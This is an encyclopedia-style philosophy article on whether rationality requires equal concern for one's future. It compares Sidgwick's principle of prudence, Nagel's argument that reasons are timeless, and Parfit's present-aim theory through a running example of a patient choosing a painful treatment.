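# Prudence, the present-aim theory and whether rationality requires concern for one's future

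## The question and Sidgwick's principle of prudence

In philosophy, prudence is concern for one's own good over one's whole life, giving no part of that life less weight merely because of when it comes. Most people think it foolish to accept a large harm later in order to avoid a small one now, but philosophers have long disputed whether it is also irrational, and if so why. Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that reason requires equal concern for every part of one's life, and Thomas Nagel defended a similar view about a century later. Derek Parfit argued instead, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that what people have reason to do depends on their present aims, within limits on which aims are rational.

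A single case separates the main positions. Ana can have a treatment today that causes her 2 units of pain and spares her 10 units in twenty years. She could instead accept the same amount of pain to spare a stranger 10 units. She cannot do both, she knows all of this for certain, and nobody else is affected.

| What Ana does | Her pain today | Her pain in twenty years | The stranger's pain | Her total | Total for both |
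|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Has the treatment | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Helps the stranger | 2 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

On the self-interest theory, each person has most reason to do what is best for them over their whole life. Only Ana's own total matters, so she should have the treatment. Helping the stranger comes last, below doing nothing, because she loses 2 units and gets no relief.

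Neutralism holds that benefits and harms give everyone reasons, whoever receives them and whenever they occur. The last column is therefore the relevant one, and it shows a tie. Ana has strong reason not to sit idle, but no more reason to spare herself than to spare the stranger.

On the present-aim theory, each person has most reason to do what best achieves his or her present aims, so what Ana should do depends on what she cares about now. If she cares about her whole future, she should have the treatment. If she cares most about the stranger, she should help the stranger. If all she wants is to get through today without pain, she should do nothing, at least on the simplest version of the theory (other versions count some aims as irrational in themselves). The dispute is about this last case, in which Ana knows exactly what is coming in twenty years and does not care.

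### What it means to say that reason requires something

A rational requirement is a demand that an agent cannot knowingly violate without being irrational. Saying that Ana is rationally required to have the treatment is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that it would be wise, or that she may reasonably choose it. Nearly everyone will grant that the treatment is the prudent choice. They disagree about whether Ana, if she understands her situation and refuses, has made a mistake in reasoning or has unusual priorities.

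The two claims are easily confused, and Brown (2023), in *A Plea for Prudence*, gives a useful way to separate them. Some philosophers treat prudence as one evaluative standpoint among several, with morality as another. A person works out what each standpoint recommends and then weighs the recommendations. Brown calls this normative pluralism. Normative monists think there is a single standpoint, practical reason, and that facts about a person's own good are some of the considerations that count within it. A pluralist can agree that prudence demands the treatment and leave open whether Ana ought, all told, to have it. Brown argues that for a monist it is not even obvious that prudence has distinctive demands. On either view, showing that prudence requires concern for the future is not enough to establish Sidgwick's claim that reason requires it.

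The word "knowingly" in the definition matters too. Suppose Ana's doctor has misread a scan and the later pain will never come. The facts give her no reason to have the treatment, but her beliefs give her an excellent one. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, calls reasons objective if they depend on the facts, whether or not the agent is aware of them, and subjective if they depend on what the agent believes or could reasonably believe. If instead the pain is coming and nobody has told Ana, she has a strong objective reason to have the treatment, but it would be absurd to call her irrational for turning it down.

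Brink takes prudence to be primarily a theory of objective reasons. When Ana deliberates, she is trying to find out what she really has reason to do, and we work out her subjective reasons by asking what she would have objective reason to do if her beliefs were true. Sidgwick had drawn the same distinction for right and wrong, and noted that a person deciding what to do cannot separate what she believes to be right from what is right. She can separate them only when she judges someone else (or, one might add, her own past actions). In the original case Ana has full and correct information, so her objective and subjective reasons coincide. The three theories still differ about what she has reason to do, so the difference between them is not about information.

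### The principle and where it comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) explains that in *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick wanted to compare the methods he found in ordinary moral thinking as a detached scientist would, rather than give advice. By a "method" he meant a way of reaching reasoned convictions about what one ought to do. The three methods were egoism, on which each person aims at his or her own greatest happiness, intuitionism, on which we know certain moral rules directly, and utilitarianism.

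The principle of prudence appears early on, in a footnote about how an egoist should add up pleasures. Jeremy Bentham had listed four features that affect the value of a pleasure or pain: intensity, duration, certainty and proximity. Sidgwick kept the first three, since he thought intensity could be traded against duration and a chance of pleasure could be valued like any other chance. But proximity, he thought, is something "it is reasonable to disregard except in so far as it diminishes uncertainty". He wrote that his feelings a year from now should matter to him just as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could forecast them equally well.

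Sidgwick gives the fuller statement some 250 pages later, after going through the rules of common-sense morality (keep promises, tell the truth, be grateful) and concluding that they stop seeming certain as soon as anyone tries to make them precise. He wants principles that are both evident and informative. "One ought to aim at one's own good" looks evident, but he worries that it is empty, since we might define "good" as what one ought to aim at. "One's good on the whole" is more informative, because it lets us think of a person's good as a quantity whose parts fall at different times, and then see that no part matters more than an equal part at another time. Later writers quote his formula for this: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now."

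Sidgwick also limits the principle to the claim that a "mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reasonable ground for greater concern. Read strictly, this covers only choices in which the date is the sole difference, such as an hour's pleasure on Tuesday or an identical hour in ten years. Brink thinks this reading is far too narrow, because most real conflicts are between unlike things, such as an evening's amusement now and a friendship later. Ana's choice is between unequal amounts, so the strict reading doesn't cover it, but the practical version Sidgwick gives on the same page does: one should not prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one. Ana violates this version if she refuses the treatment only because the 10 units are twenty years off.

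Prudence rests on temporal neutrality, the idea that the timing of a benefit or harm within a life has no significance in itself. Temporal neutrality is wider than prudence, because one can be neutral in this way about anybody's life. Brink quotes Adam Smith, who imagined an impartial spectator watching a man toil today for a more comfortable future. The spectator does not feel the man's fatigue or appetites, so he sees the present and the future at nearly the same distance, and he approves. A neutralist and a self-interest theorist are equally impartial about time. Both count Ana's later pain at the full 10 units, and they disagree only about the stranger.

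### What the principle allows

A person can accept all this and still treat different years very differently, most simply because the future is uncertain. Suppose there is only a 15 per cent chance that the later pain will come, perhaps because Ana is already old and may not live to feel it. The treatment then spares her 1.5 units on average but imposes 2, so she can decline it without any bias towards the present. If the chance is above 20 per cent, the treatment is worth having. On Brink's account, the uncertainty changes only her subjective reasons, so if the pain was in fact coming, she had objective reason to prevent it all along.

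Years can also differ in how much happiness a person can get from them. Sidgwick allows that a week ten years from now may matter more than a week now "through an increase in our means or capacities of happiness". If a long holiday would bring Ana 4 units of happiness this year, while she is exhausted, and 9 units in ten years' time, she does well to wait because the later holiday is the bigger good, not because it is later. The same reasoning can favour the present if her capacities are about to decline. Brink draws an analogy with a parent of two children, one of whom has a serious physical disability. Equal concern for both may mean spending far more on the disabled child's medical care, and equal concern for all parts of a life may likewise mean putting most of one's resources into its prime.

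Brink then raises a possibility Sidgwick did not consider. Some philosophers, including David Velleman, think a life's narrative shape affects its value. On such a view, one could hold that if two lives contain the same misfortunes and successes, the life in which the misfortunes come first is better than the one in which they come last. Brink does not defend this view but thinks it is coherent and compatible with temporal neutrality. Someone who holds it puts the good years late because doing so makes the whole life better.

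This extension has a price. Sidgwick pictured a person's good as a mathematical whole made up of parts, and a view on which the order of the parts matters gives up that picture. It also raises the suspicion that anyone could now excuse any bias by announcing that it improves the shape of his life. I do not think the suspicion is fatal,

 a defender of the extension might reply, because there is a way to tell the two apart. A preference for a life that improves picks out the same life whether Ana considers it at twenty or at seventy. A preference for having good things soon does not, since what counts as soon moves along with her.

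None of this depends on a particular account of a person's good. Sidgwick was a hedonist, who thought that only pleasure is good in itself, but he said that the principle applies equally to other views. On a desire-based account, a person's good lies in getting what he or she wants, or would want with better information. On an objective account, it lies in things like knowledge, achievement and friendship, or in developing one's capacities. Ana's units could measure any of these. Dale Dorsey's *A Theory of Prudence* (2021) is a recent example. Brown reports that Dorsey holds both that nothing is good for a person unless that person values it under certain idealised conditions, and that prudence requires people to do the best they can for their lives as a whole, with no special weight for any period.

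### Is the principle self-evident?

Sidgwick offered no proof of the principle. He thought that anyone who reflects on it will see that it is true, just as they see that adding equals to equals gives equals. He did not think "I ought to keep my promises" was self-evident in this way. Frank Ramsey agreed with him about prudence, and in a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save he described temporal bias as "ethically indefensible", a remark Brink cites alongside Sidgwick's. John Rawls also agreed, writing in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that for an individual the avoidance of pure time preference is "a feature of the rational". He repeated Sidgwick's allowances for uncertainty and for changing capacities. Scheffler quotes Rawls's passage at length in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* (2021) and calls the view a rare point of agreement between leading Kantian and utilitarian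 philosophers.

The two endorsements are uneven as evidence. Ramsey wrote "ethically", and a practice can be morally wrong without being irrational. Rawls was talking about rationality, but he credits the point to Sidgwick, so his endorsement is hardly independent support.

Sidgwick set four demanding conditions for self-evidence. The terms of the proposition must be clear and precise. It must still seem evident after careful reflection, once one has ruled out habit and wishful thinking. It must be consistent with everything else one takes to be self-evident. And other competent people must not deny it. Truth is the same for all minds, so if I have no more reason to suspect an error in your mind than in mine, your dissent should weaken my confidence.

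Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that Sidgwick spent ten chapters using these tests to reject the rules of common-sense morality, then barely applied them to his own principles. The most damaging test is clarity. On one reading, the principle of prudence is purely negative and only forbids caring more about your good at one time than at another. If Ana were indifferent to her own pain at every time, including today, she would comply with the principle even if she refused the treatment. Some commentators accept this reading, and Sidgwick's phrase "all that the principle affirms" supports it. Hurka thinks that, on balance, Sidgwick meant the positive claim that one ought to seek one's own good on the whole, since he later restates the principle that way and treats it as the basis of egoism.

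The positive reading itself has a weak and a strong version. On the weak version, Ana ought to promote her own good other things being equal, so the stranger's pain can still match or outweigh hers. On the strong version, which is the self-interest theory, she ought to promote her own good whatever else is at stake. Hurka charges that Sidgwick moved between the two. He needed the weak claim when he built temporal neutrality into utilitarianism, and the strong one when he based egoism on it. Only the weak claim has much chance of seeming obvious to everyone.

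The strong claim also conflicts with Sidgwick's companion principle of benevolence, on which each person must give another's good as much weight as his or her own. If the stranger's pain is 11 units rather than 10, Ana still suffers less by having the treatment (2 units rather than 12), but the two of them together suffer less if she helps the stranger (12 units rather than 13). If each principle is to settle what she ought to do, they contradict each other. Sidgwick knew this and called the conflict the dualism of the practical reason, but he put off discussing it until the end of the book. Anthony Skelton and Robert Shaver have suggested a weaker interpretation that avoids the contradiction, on which both principles hold only other things being equal. Hurka answers that this also removes the dualism, which Sidgwick plainly believed in.

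The fact that a person's good is a quantity spread over time does not by itself show that favouring one portion is arbitrary. Hurka replies that pleasures and pains are also parts of a larger whole, a person's total feeling, yet nobody concludes that we must promote our pains as eagerly as our pleasures. We say that this whole is the wrong one to consider, and someone who cares only about the present can say the same about the whole of a life. To know which whole matters, and which of its parts are alike in the relevant way, we must already know whether timing matters.

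The remaining condition is agreement. Hurka complains that Sidgwick appeals to just two philosophers, Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant, and they give him even less support on prudence in particular. Sidgwick concedes in a footnote that Clarke recognises the reasonableness of prudence only indirectly, and he reports but rejects Kant's view that a person's own happiness is a duty only as part of the happiness of mankind. Elsewhere in the book he has better support from Bishop Butler, who thought we cannot justify any pursuit to ourselves in a cool hour unless it is at least not contrary to our happiness. This supports self-love but has little bearing on whether the timing of a good matters. Bentham, Sidgwick's great predecessor on that question, had listed proximity among the things that affect a pleasure's value.

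Sidgwick also claimed that ordinary people agree with him. He wrote that equal concern for all parts of one's life is perhaps the most prominent element in the common notion of rational, as opposed to impulsive, pleasure-seeking. Scheffler thinks he was "almost certainly mistaken", because most of us have robust preferences that are inconsistent with the principle, even though it sounds like common sense.

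How much this proves depends on the preference. People who put off the dentist usually admit that they are being foolish, so they have not rejected the principle they violate. Brink relies on this point when he observes that we almost always regard such bias as a mistake. But most people would also rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them, and they do not think this foolish. Here common sense seems to disagree with Sidgwick. A defender of Sidgwick could claim self-evidence only for comparisons between the present and the future. That restriction is awkward, because yesterday is as much a part of Ana's life as tomorrow, and the argument from parts and wholes gives no reason to leave the past out.

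Even the reduced principle does not apply to the version of Ana who wants only to get through today. It may be obvious that someone who cares about her future pain should not care less about it merely because it is far off, but it is much less obvious that she must care about it at all, which is what a present-aim theorist denies. Sidgwick cannot answer that denial by reporting how evident the principle seems to him, because his own test requires agreement. He partly saw the difficulty, since he later allowed that one may fairly ask an egoist why anyone should give up a present pleasure for a greater future one.

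## Nagel's argument that reasons are timeless

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel tried to explain why a person should give up something now for the sake of her future, without claiming that the answer is self-evident. He argued that someone who sees no reason to provide for her future has failed to grasp that the present is only one time among others in her life.

Nagel argued against the desire theory of reasons, on which an agent's reasons for action come from his or her desires at the time of acting. Philosophers often call this view Humean, after David Hume. On this theory, the version of Ana who cares only about today has no reason to have the treatment.

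The argument runs through chapters V to VIII of the book and has roughly these steps:

1. Whenever a person acts for the sake of her future good, it is true that she wants that good. But this follows from the fact that the prospect moved her, and does not show that a separate desire supplied the motive.
2. So a prudential reason need not have a present desire among its conditions.
3. If reasons came only from present desires, a person could have reason now to prepare for what she will have reason not to do, no reason to prepare for what she will want to do, and reason now to do what she will have reason to undo.
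4. These results are absurd, so the reasons a person expects to have later must be able to give her reasons now.
5. They can do so because reasons are timeless. Whatever gives someone reason to bring about an event also gives her reason, at any earlier time, to promote it.
6. Someone who accepts only reasons tied to the present cannot see the present as one time among others, or herself as one person who exists at all of them.
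7. So anyone who knows that she has a future has reason to provide for it, whether or not she now wants to.

The first two steps are supposed to show only that prudence without a present desire is possible, and the later steps that it is required.

### Does every prudent act need a present desire?

Nagel divides desires into two kinds. An unmotivated desire, as Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, is one that "just assails us", such as hunger. It has causes, such as a lack of food, but no thinking leads up to it. A motivated desire comes from something else that the person thinks or wants. For example, if Ana is hungry and believes there is no food in the house, she comes to want to go shopping.

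Everyone agrees that some desires are motivated. The desire theorist adds that every motivated desire can be traced back to an unmotivated one, which Nagel denies. Suppose Ana has the treatment because she believes that it will spare her 10 units of pain. She then wants to avoid that pain, in the sense that anyone who acts for a goal wants that goal. Nagel grants this but thinks it trivial. He writes that the desire is a necessary condition for the belief to move her, "but only a logically necessary condition". Her belief explains both her action and her desire, so we need not suppose that the desire came first and gave the belief its power to motivate her.

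In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden thinks this short passage is a bad argument, though a very well-regarded one. Philippa Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy all endorsed it, and Dancy extended it to every desire. Pigden's counterexample is that if John is a son, it is a conceptual truth that he has or has had parents, but nobody concludes that his parents had no causal role in producing him. Likewise, if acting on a belief about the future conceptually involves having a desire, the desire may still be one of the causes of the act. Nagel took the conceptual link to show that desiring involves less than we thought, but it could equally show that acting on a belief involves more.

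A defender might say that Nagel was making only a modest point in the passage, namely that the truism that whoever acts for a goal wants it does not entail that a prior desire must cause every act. Pigden replies that this would show only that motivation without a prior desire is conceivable, as flying pigs are, whereas Nagel needs it to happen. He adds that even the modest point holds only if "desire" is not a causal concept. If wanting something consists partly in being disposed to do what one thinks will get it, the truism already implies a cause.

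To find out whether people think of desires as causes, Pigden gave a questionnaire to 139 first-year students at Oxford Brookes and Otago. In one example, Alice flips a switch because she believes this will turn on the light. About 72 per cent of the Oxford Brookes students and 89 per cent of those at Otago agreed that a desire for light caused her to flip it. This is fairly weak evidence, since the question itself suggested that a desire might be the cause, and the questionnaire measured the ordinary concept of desire rather than how people's minds work.

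Nagel could concede most of this. The parents example shows that the desire may be a cause of the act, but not where the desire came from. If Ana's belief about the coming pain produced her desire to avoid it, the desire could be an intermediate cause of the act while the belief supplied the reason. Pigden doubts that a belief could produce a desire in someone with no relevant earlier desire. He describes a callous man who knows he could relieve another person's suffering and is unmoved, and says that this callousness does not seem to be a defect in the man's rational capacities. Nagel thinks such indifference is a rational defect, and in the rest of his argument he tries to prove this for indifference to one's own future.

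### Three absurd results and a persimmon

On the desire theory, any present desire can give a reason to act towards its object, but a desire one merely expects to have gives no reason by itself. In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, MacIntosh (2001) sets out the three results that Nagel derives from these claims.

On the desire theory, a person may have reason to prepare for something even though she foresees that her later desires will give her reason not to do it. In Nagel's example, someone has a short-lived desire today to eat a persimmon tomorrow. The theory implies that she has a reason to buy one, even if she knows that by tomorrow she won't want it or will find the taste disgusting.

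She may also have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want. Suppose the shops will be closed tomorrow, but she has just eaten a large lunch and has no present desire about tomorrow's meals. She knows she will be hungry, but on the desire theory this gives her no reason to buy food today. Ana's refusal of the treatment has the same structure, though much more is at stake.

Finally, she may have reason to do something that she expects to have reason to undo. If she wants her hall black today and knows she will want it white by Friday, she has reason to paint it black now and reason to repaint it white on Friday.

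Ana's case is an objection to the theory's claim that expected desires give no reasons, while the persimmon case is an objection to its claim that present desires always do. One could give up the first claim and keep the second, so that Ana would have a reason to be treated and the persimmon buyer would still have some reason to go shopping. Nagel wanted to reject both. He also imagined a man who comes to want to become a policeman on his thirty-fifth birthday, for no reason to do with the future, and who does not expect the desire to last. Nagel thought it would be very peculiar for the man to act on this desire rather than treat it as a nervous symptom.

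Nagel argues that the Humean needs present desires for future things to count, even though denying that they count would be the easiest way to avoid the problem. On the desire theory, only a present desire about her future could make it rational for Ana to have the treatment. If that desire counts, it is hard to see why the desire for tomorrow's persimmon should not.

Maslen (2002), in *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon*, replies that Humeanism, correctly understood, can account for both prudent conduct and other conduct that comes from present desires with future objects. On Maslen's definition, an agent has a reason for an intentional action if and only if it fulfils a current desire or is a means to fulfilling one. The persimmon buyer therefore has a reason, and the Humean has to explain why she still looks irrational.

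A Humean could give at least two explanations. Most people who want a persimmon tomorrow want it on the condition that they will still feel like eating one then, and if they know they won't, their desire does not favour buying one. Most people also want now to avoid wasting money and to enjoy tomorrow's food, and these desires easily outweigh a whim. A Humean might think this covers every persimmon buyer one is likely to meet, but it does not cover someone whose desire is unconditional and who has no competing desires. The Humean has to accept that she acts reasonably, if eccentrically. That is not very hard to accept about a piece of fruit. It is much harder to accept about Ana, who would be letting herself in for 10 units of pain, so her case is the more serious test.

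### The present as one time among others

Nagel argues instead that reasons are general. If there is a reason to do something on one occasion, we must be able to describe it in terms that allow the same reason to be present on other occasions. Suppose Ana's pain will come on 1 June 2046. If its badness gives her reason to stop it on that day, it also gives her reason to do anything earlier that would prevent it. This reason is timeless. As Piper explains, it covers a class of acts that would promote the end, and the only limit on their timing is that they cannot come after the end. A dated reason is a timeless reason applied to the moment of action. If the clinic has a free appointment this afternoon, Ana has a dated reason to go this afternoon.

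Nagel distinguishes tensed judgements from tenseless ones. "The train is leaving now" is tensed and can truthfully be said only as the train leaves, while "The train leaves at 9.15 on 1 June 2046" is tenseless and can truthfully be said in any year. Similarly, Ana will be able to think "I have reason to get rid of this pain now" on the day, but she can think "Ana has reason to be rid of her pain on 1 June 2046" at any time, including today. Nagel holds that the tensed judgement implies the tenseless one.

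Nagel also holds that to judge that one has a reason is to accept a justification for acting, not just to note a fact. In 2046 Ana will accept a justification for preventing her pain. If she now makes the tenseless judgement about the same pain but accepts no justification for preventing it, she is judging her situation in 2046 differently from how she will judge it then. Nagel calls this dissociation. She cannot regard 2046 as a time just as real as today, or the woman in pain as fully herself.

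Piper notes that Nagel thought someone who acted only on dated reasons would have no reason to prepare for anything or to regret having ignored her earlier reasons, and that this would undermine future-directed action altogether. The last claim seems too strong. The desire theory allows present desires about the future, so someone who now wants to finish a novel has reason to plan the next three years around it.

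Ana can reply more directly to the whole charge by saying that she has no doubts about 2046. She expects the pain, knows it will be hers, and knows that she will then have every reason to want it gone. But she thinks that reason applies only in 2046. Her view can be stated tenselessly as the principle that, at every time, a person has reason to do what serves the desires she has at that time. This principle treats the present like every other moment, so it would be a mistake to accuse someone who holds it of thinking that only the present is real.

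Nagel would answer that her tenseless judgement is hollow because it does not move her. But on her principle this is not strange. She accepts that a certain consideration justifies action in 2046, and in 2046 it will move her. To show that it must move her today, we would have to assume that a justification for acting at one time is also a justification for promoting the act's end at all earlier times, which is what Nagel means by saying that reasons are timeless. Step 6 therefore does not independently support step 5, so the argument now depends on how absurd one finds the results in step 3.

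Personal identity does not supply the missing step in Nagel's argument either. Piper points out that a person can change her mind about very important things and still be the same person, so the fact that I will exist later does not by itself make my later interests mine now. Even if they were mine now, a present desire to look after my present interests would be enough to explain prudence, and the desire theorist can accept that.

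Piper also asks how a timeless reason could make anyone do anything. Nagel's opponents say that each act must have a present cause, and that this cause is a desire. Piper observes that Nagel's own phrase for the alternative, "motivational action at a distance", sounds like backwards causation, as if a pain in 2046 caused Ana to act today. Saying that the reason itself moves her raises another problem, because a reason, as Piper puts it, is an abstract object, and abstract objects do not cause events. A timeless reason also could not explain why she goes to the clinic this afternoon and not next March, since it applies equally to acts on many dates.

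The sensible answer is that Ana's present belief about the pain causes her to act, and that the timeless reason is what she believes in. Her belief that the appointment is this afternoon explains the timing. Piper also objects that if a judgement moves a person simply by occurring, an unfounded judgement will move her as effectively as a sound one, so its power to move her does not show that it is rational. That is true, but it is equally true of ordinary inference. Believing the premises of an argument can cause someone to believe its conclusion whether the argument is good or bad, and we still think that some people infer things because the premises support them. Nagel himself compared practical reasoning with theoretical reasoning, and the comparison explains how a belief about the future could move Ana. To show that she is irrational if it doesn't, he still needs the charge of dissociation.

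### MacIntosh on changing one's desires

MacIntosh defends the desire theory by asking which desires a rational person could come to have. He starts with someone whose preferences are well ordered, which means that they rank all the outcomes her acts might have, contain no circles, and are precise enough to settle which risks she should take. Such a person has reason to do whatever makes the things she prefers more likely. But keeping or changing a preference can also make them more likely, so her preferences give her reasons about which preferences to have. If keeping them would best serve their aims, she must keep them. If replacing them would serve those aims better, she must replace them. If it makes no difference, she may do either. (Someone with no preferences at all may start with any she likes.)

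MacIntosh then goes through the ways in which a later desire might be related to an earlier one.

| Relation | Example | Why the two do not compete |
|---|---|---|
| They are the same | She prefers collecting peaches to collecting rocks, now and later | Nothing has changed |
| The later one is for a means | On Friday she wants to be in Montreal on Monday, and on Monday she wants to board the plane | The desire to board has no force until it is time to board |
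| The earlier one already implies the later | She wants peaches and learns that they are a fruit | She wanted a kind of fruit all along |
| The earlier one has become hopeless | Peaches die out, and she decides to be a philosopher | No act could serve the old desire any more |
| Having the later one serves the earlier | She wants only a short prison sentence, but others will help her only if she comes to care about keeping agreements | The old desire requires its own replacement |
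| The later one will come regardless | Growing older will replace her desire with one that is incompatible with it | Each governs her choices only while she has it |

He concludes that reason does not require her to serve both desires at once in any of these cases, so she never faces conflicting requirements under the desire theory.

The last row covers Ana's case, since she will want relief in 2046 whatever she wants now. For MacIntosh, the mere fact that she will have this desire gives her no reason to have the treatment, though the desire can affect her reasons in other ways. She might now want her future desires to be satisfied. Satisfying them might help with something else she wants, as when a writer who isn't hungry buys food so that she can work later. Or she might have to plan around the future desire. Someone who expects to want children might train for a less demanding career than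 the one she now prefers, because she foresees that she would not succeed in the demanding one. But if Ana cares only about today, none of this applies, and on this view she has no reason to have the treatment.

Nagel called this verdict absurd. MacIntosh accepts it, and thinks that demanding more prudence would disrespect the reasons people have at each stage of their lives. His theory shows that the desire theory is consistent, but this does little to answer Nagel's complaint that the desire theory is unbelievable.

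MacIntosh's theory also has an odd consequence in the persimmon case. If the buyer loses her desire overnight, she becomes less likely to eat a persimmon, so by the rule above she ought to have kept the desire. But people often lose passing fancies without being irrational. MacIntosh could reply that such changes are non-rational, like those that come with age. In a note, though, he wonders whether it is rational at all to act on desires acquired in that way, and calls this "a big issue". It matters especially for prudence, because many of the future desires that a prudent person provides for, such as hunger or the wish to be out of pain, do not come from her earlier desires by any reasoning.

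MacIntosh also argues against timeless reasons, using a case of Gregory Kavka's. A leader wants to minimise harm. An enemy will probably launch a nuclear attack unless she acquires a genuine desire to retaliate, which the enemy can detect. Retaliation would do nothing but harm, so her desire to minimise harm gives her reason to acquire a desire for something harmful. MacIntosh argues that if the timeless badness of harm determines both what she should do and what she should desire, then she is both required and forbidden to form the new desire. He concludes that reasons must change along with the desires a person rightly acquires.

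Nagel can answer that it is sometimes worth acquiring an irrational desire. He might say that if someone offered me a fortune to believe that the earth is flat, I would have good reason to take a pill that made me believe it, but no evidence that it was true. MacIntosh considers an answer of this kind and objects that, on Nagel's view, acting involves desiring, so a duty to bring about good outcomes implies a duty to have the desires that lead to them. But the leader has that duty only while having those desires leads to good outcomes, and here it does not. Her reason to prevent harm is the same before and after she changes, although the means of preventing it are different.

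### Having some weight and having equal weight

Even if Nagel is right that a future desire or interest can give a present reason, it does not follow that all times count equally. Suppose Ana accepts that her pain in 2046 gives her a reason today, whatever she now wants, but she gives that pain only 15 per cent of the weight of a pain today, and so refuses the treatment. Her view is consistent with Nagel's claim but violates Sidgwick's principle of equal concern for all times.

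Nagel could reply that the strength of a reason is timeless too. From a tenseless standpoint no date is "now", so there is no fixed point from which to measure how far off the pain is. Ana can again respond with a general rule that, at every date, a pain twenty years later counts for 15 per cent of its full weight. If the first relativised principle was acceptable, this one is hard to rule out.

A person can also weight parts of her life unequally without reference to the present. She might believe that a year of happiness in her prime counts for twice as much as an equally happy year in old age. She could hold this view at both twenty and eighty and state it without tenses, so she would not be dissociated from any part of her life. Getting from timeless reasons to Sidgwick's equal concern therefore requires a further premise about how strong the reasons are. Nagel had doubts about cases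 in which a person's ideals conflict over time.

### From other times to other people

Nagel was working towards an account of altruism, and he began with prudence because, as Piper explains, altruistic reasons depend on self-interested ones. Ana can act for the stranger's benefit only if the stranger has interests of his own, so Nagel first had to settle what kind of reason a person's interests provide. He then repeated the argument with persons in place of times. The counterpart of the tenseless judgement is an impersonal one, in which Ana describes the situation without saying which person she is. If she accepts a justification for relieving pain when she thinks of it as hers, but not when she thinks of it only as someone's, Nagel calls her a practical solipsist, because she fails to see herself as one person among others who are equally real.

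Piper doubts that this follows. A person may have strong sympathy for others and a vivid sense that they are real, yet never think of herself as merely "someone". According to Das (2003), in *Prudence, Identity, and Value*, Nagel's book concluded that the only acceptable reasons are timeless and agent-neutral (holding for everybody), but Nagel later abandoned the claim about agent-neutrality. That makes the argument about prudence harder to defend. If Ana can accept that the stranger is real and still have reasons he does not share, Nagel needs to explain why she cannot accept that 2046 is real and still have reasons today that she will not have then.

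## The present-aim theory and whether any aims are irrational

Nagel tried to show that if Ana ignores the pain she will feel in 2046, she has misunderstood something about time or about herself. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thought that a person who makes no such mistake could still be open to criticism, because what she cares about, or fails to care about, could be irrational in itself. Followers of Hume deny that this is possible. If they are right, a present-aim theorist has to approve of Ana's refusal whenever it suits what she now wants.

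### Three versions of the theory

Parfit describes three versions of the present-aim theory:

- On the instrumental version, each person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires he or she has now.
- On the deliberative version, each person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve what he or she would want now after "ideal deliberation", which means knowing the relevant facts, thinking clearly and being free from distorting influences.
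- On the critical version, some desires are irrational in themselves, and reason may require others. If someone knows the facts, thinks clearly and has a set of desires that is not irrational, she has most reason to do what would best fulfil those of her present desires that are not irrational.

Parfit uses "desires" to mean all of a person's aims, including intentions and projects, but not desires for mere means. If someone wants to visit a library only to meet a librarian, and a friend introduces them elsewhere, it doesn't matter that the library visit never happens. Stronger desires count for more, though several weaker ones can together outweigh the strongest. In the deliberative version, the relevant facts are those that would change the person's desires if she knew them.

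On the critical version, a set of desires can be irrational even if each desire is fine on its own, for example when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A set can also be irrational because it lacks a required desire. Parfit uses "irrational" more broadly than usual here, to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree. He compares the ordinary sense of "irrational" to "wicked", which is at the far end of a scale of moral criticism. So if he calls a desire rationally required, someone who lacks it is open to rational criticism but need not be irrational in the ordinary sense.

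Now suppose Ana is 55, cares in the normal way about the next 15 years, and does not care what happens to her after 70. The treatment causes her 2 units of pain today and spares her 10 units when she is 75.

On the instrumental version, she should refuse. The treatment would serve none of her present desires, and it would frustrate her desire to avoid pain today. Hume accepted results like this, and wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "even my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". As Chappell explains in *Parfit's Ethics*, the most straightforward desire-based views do not allow for rational evaluation of desires themselves, so on these views practical rationality requires only choosing effective means.

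On the deliberative version, whether she has reason to have the treatment depends on why she is indifferent. If she has never known an old person well, and an afternoon with someone who has the condition would change what she wants, then she has reason to have the treatment today, even though nothing she wants today favours it. But she may instead be a nurse who has looked after old people for thirty years, knows how much the condition hurts, and still does not care. If no further fact would move her, the deliberative version gives the same result as the instrumental one.

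A deliberative theorist may protest that nobody could think clearly about such pain and remain indifferent to it. Parfit replies that this is either a definition or a prediction. If the theorist defines clear thinking to exclude the nurse's indifference, he has already decided that it is irrational, which the critical version allows and his own does not. If he is predicting how well-informed people would feel, he may be right, though it is hard to know. But a complete theory of rationality should cover the nurse even if nobody like her exists.

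The critical version implies nothing about what the nurse should do until someone specifies which desires are irrational and which are required. If reason requires her to care about her old age, she has reason to have the treatment whether or not she wants it. If it doesn't, and her indifference is not irrational in some other way, she should refuse.

### Present aims about the future

The present-aim theory differs from what Parfit calls the Egoism of the Present, which in its hedonistic form holds that each person has most reason to do whatever will most improve his present state of mind. Parfit imagines being in agony that will end for good if he endures it for one more minute. If he presses a button, the agony will stop at once, but it will return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. A person who accepted the hedonistic view should press the button. A present-aim theorist would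 normally advise against it, because almost anyone in that position has a present desire not to spend fifty years in agony.

"Present" therefore refers to when the person has the aim, and what she aims at can be decades away. Parfit puts the two views at opposite extremes. On the instrumental version, any act could be rational, given suitable desires, whereas on the hedonistic Egoism of the Present, only one kind of act is ever rational.

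This makes it fairly easy for a desire theorist to recommend prudence to anyone who now cares about her future. Let *w* be the weight Ana now gives to a unit of pain in twenty years, compared with a unit today. If she cares about nothing else that is at stake, the treatment best serves her present desires when 10*w* > 2, or *w* > 0.2. She doesn't need to be temporally neutral (*w* = 1). Someone who gives her later pain only a quarter of its full weight should still have the treatment, though Sidgwick would criticise her attitude.

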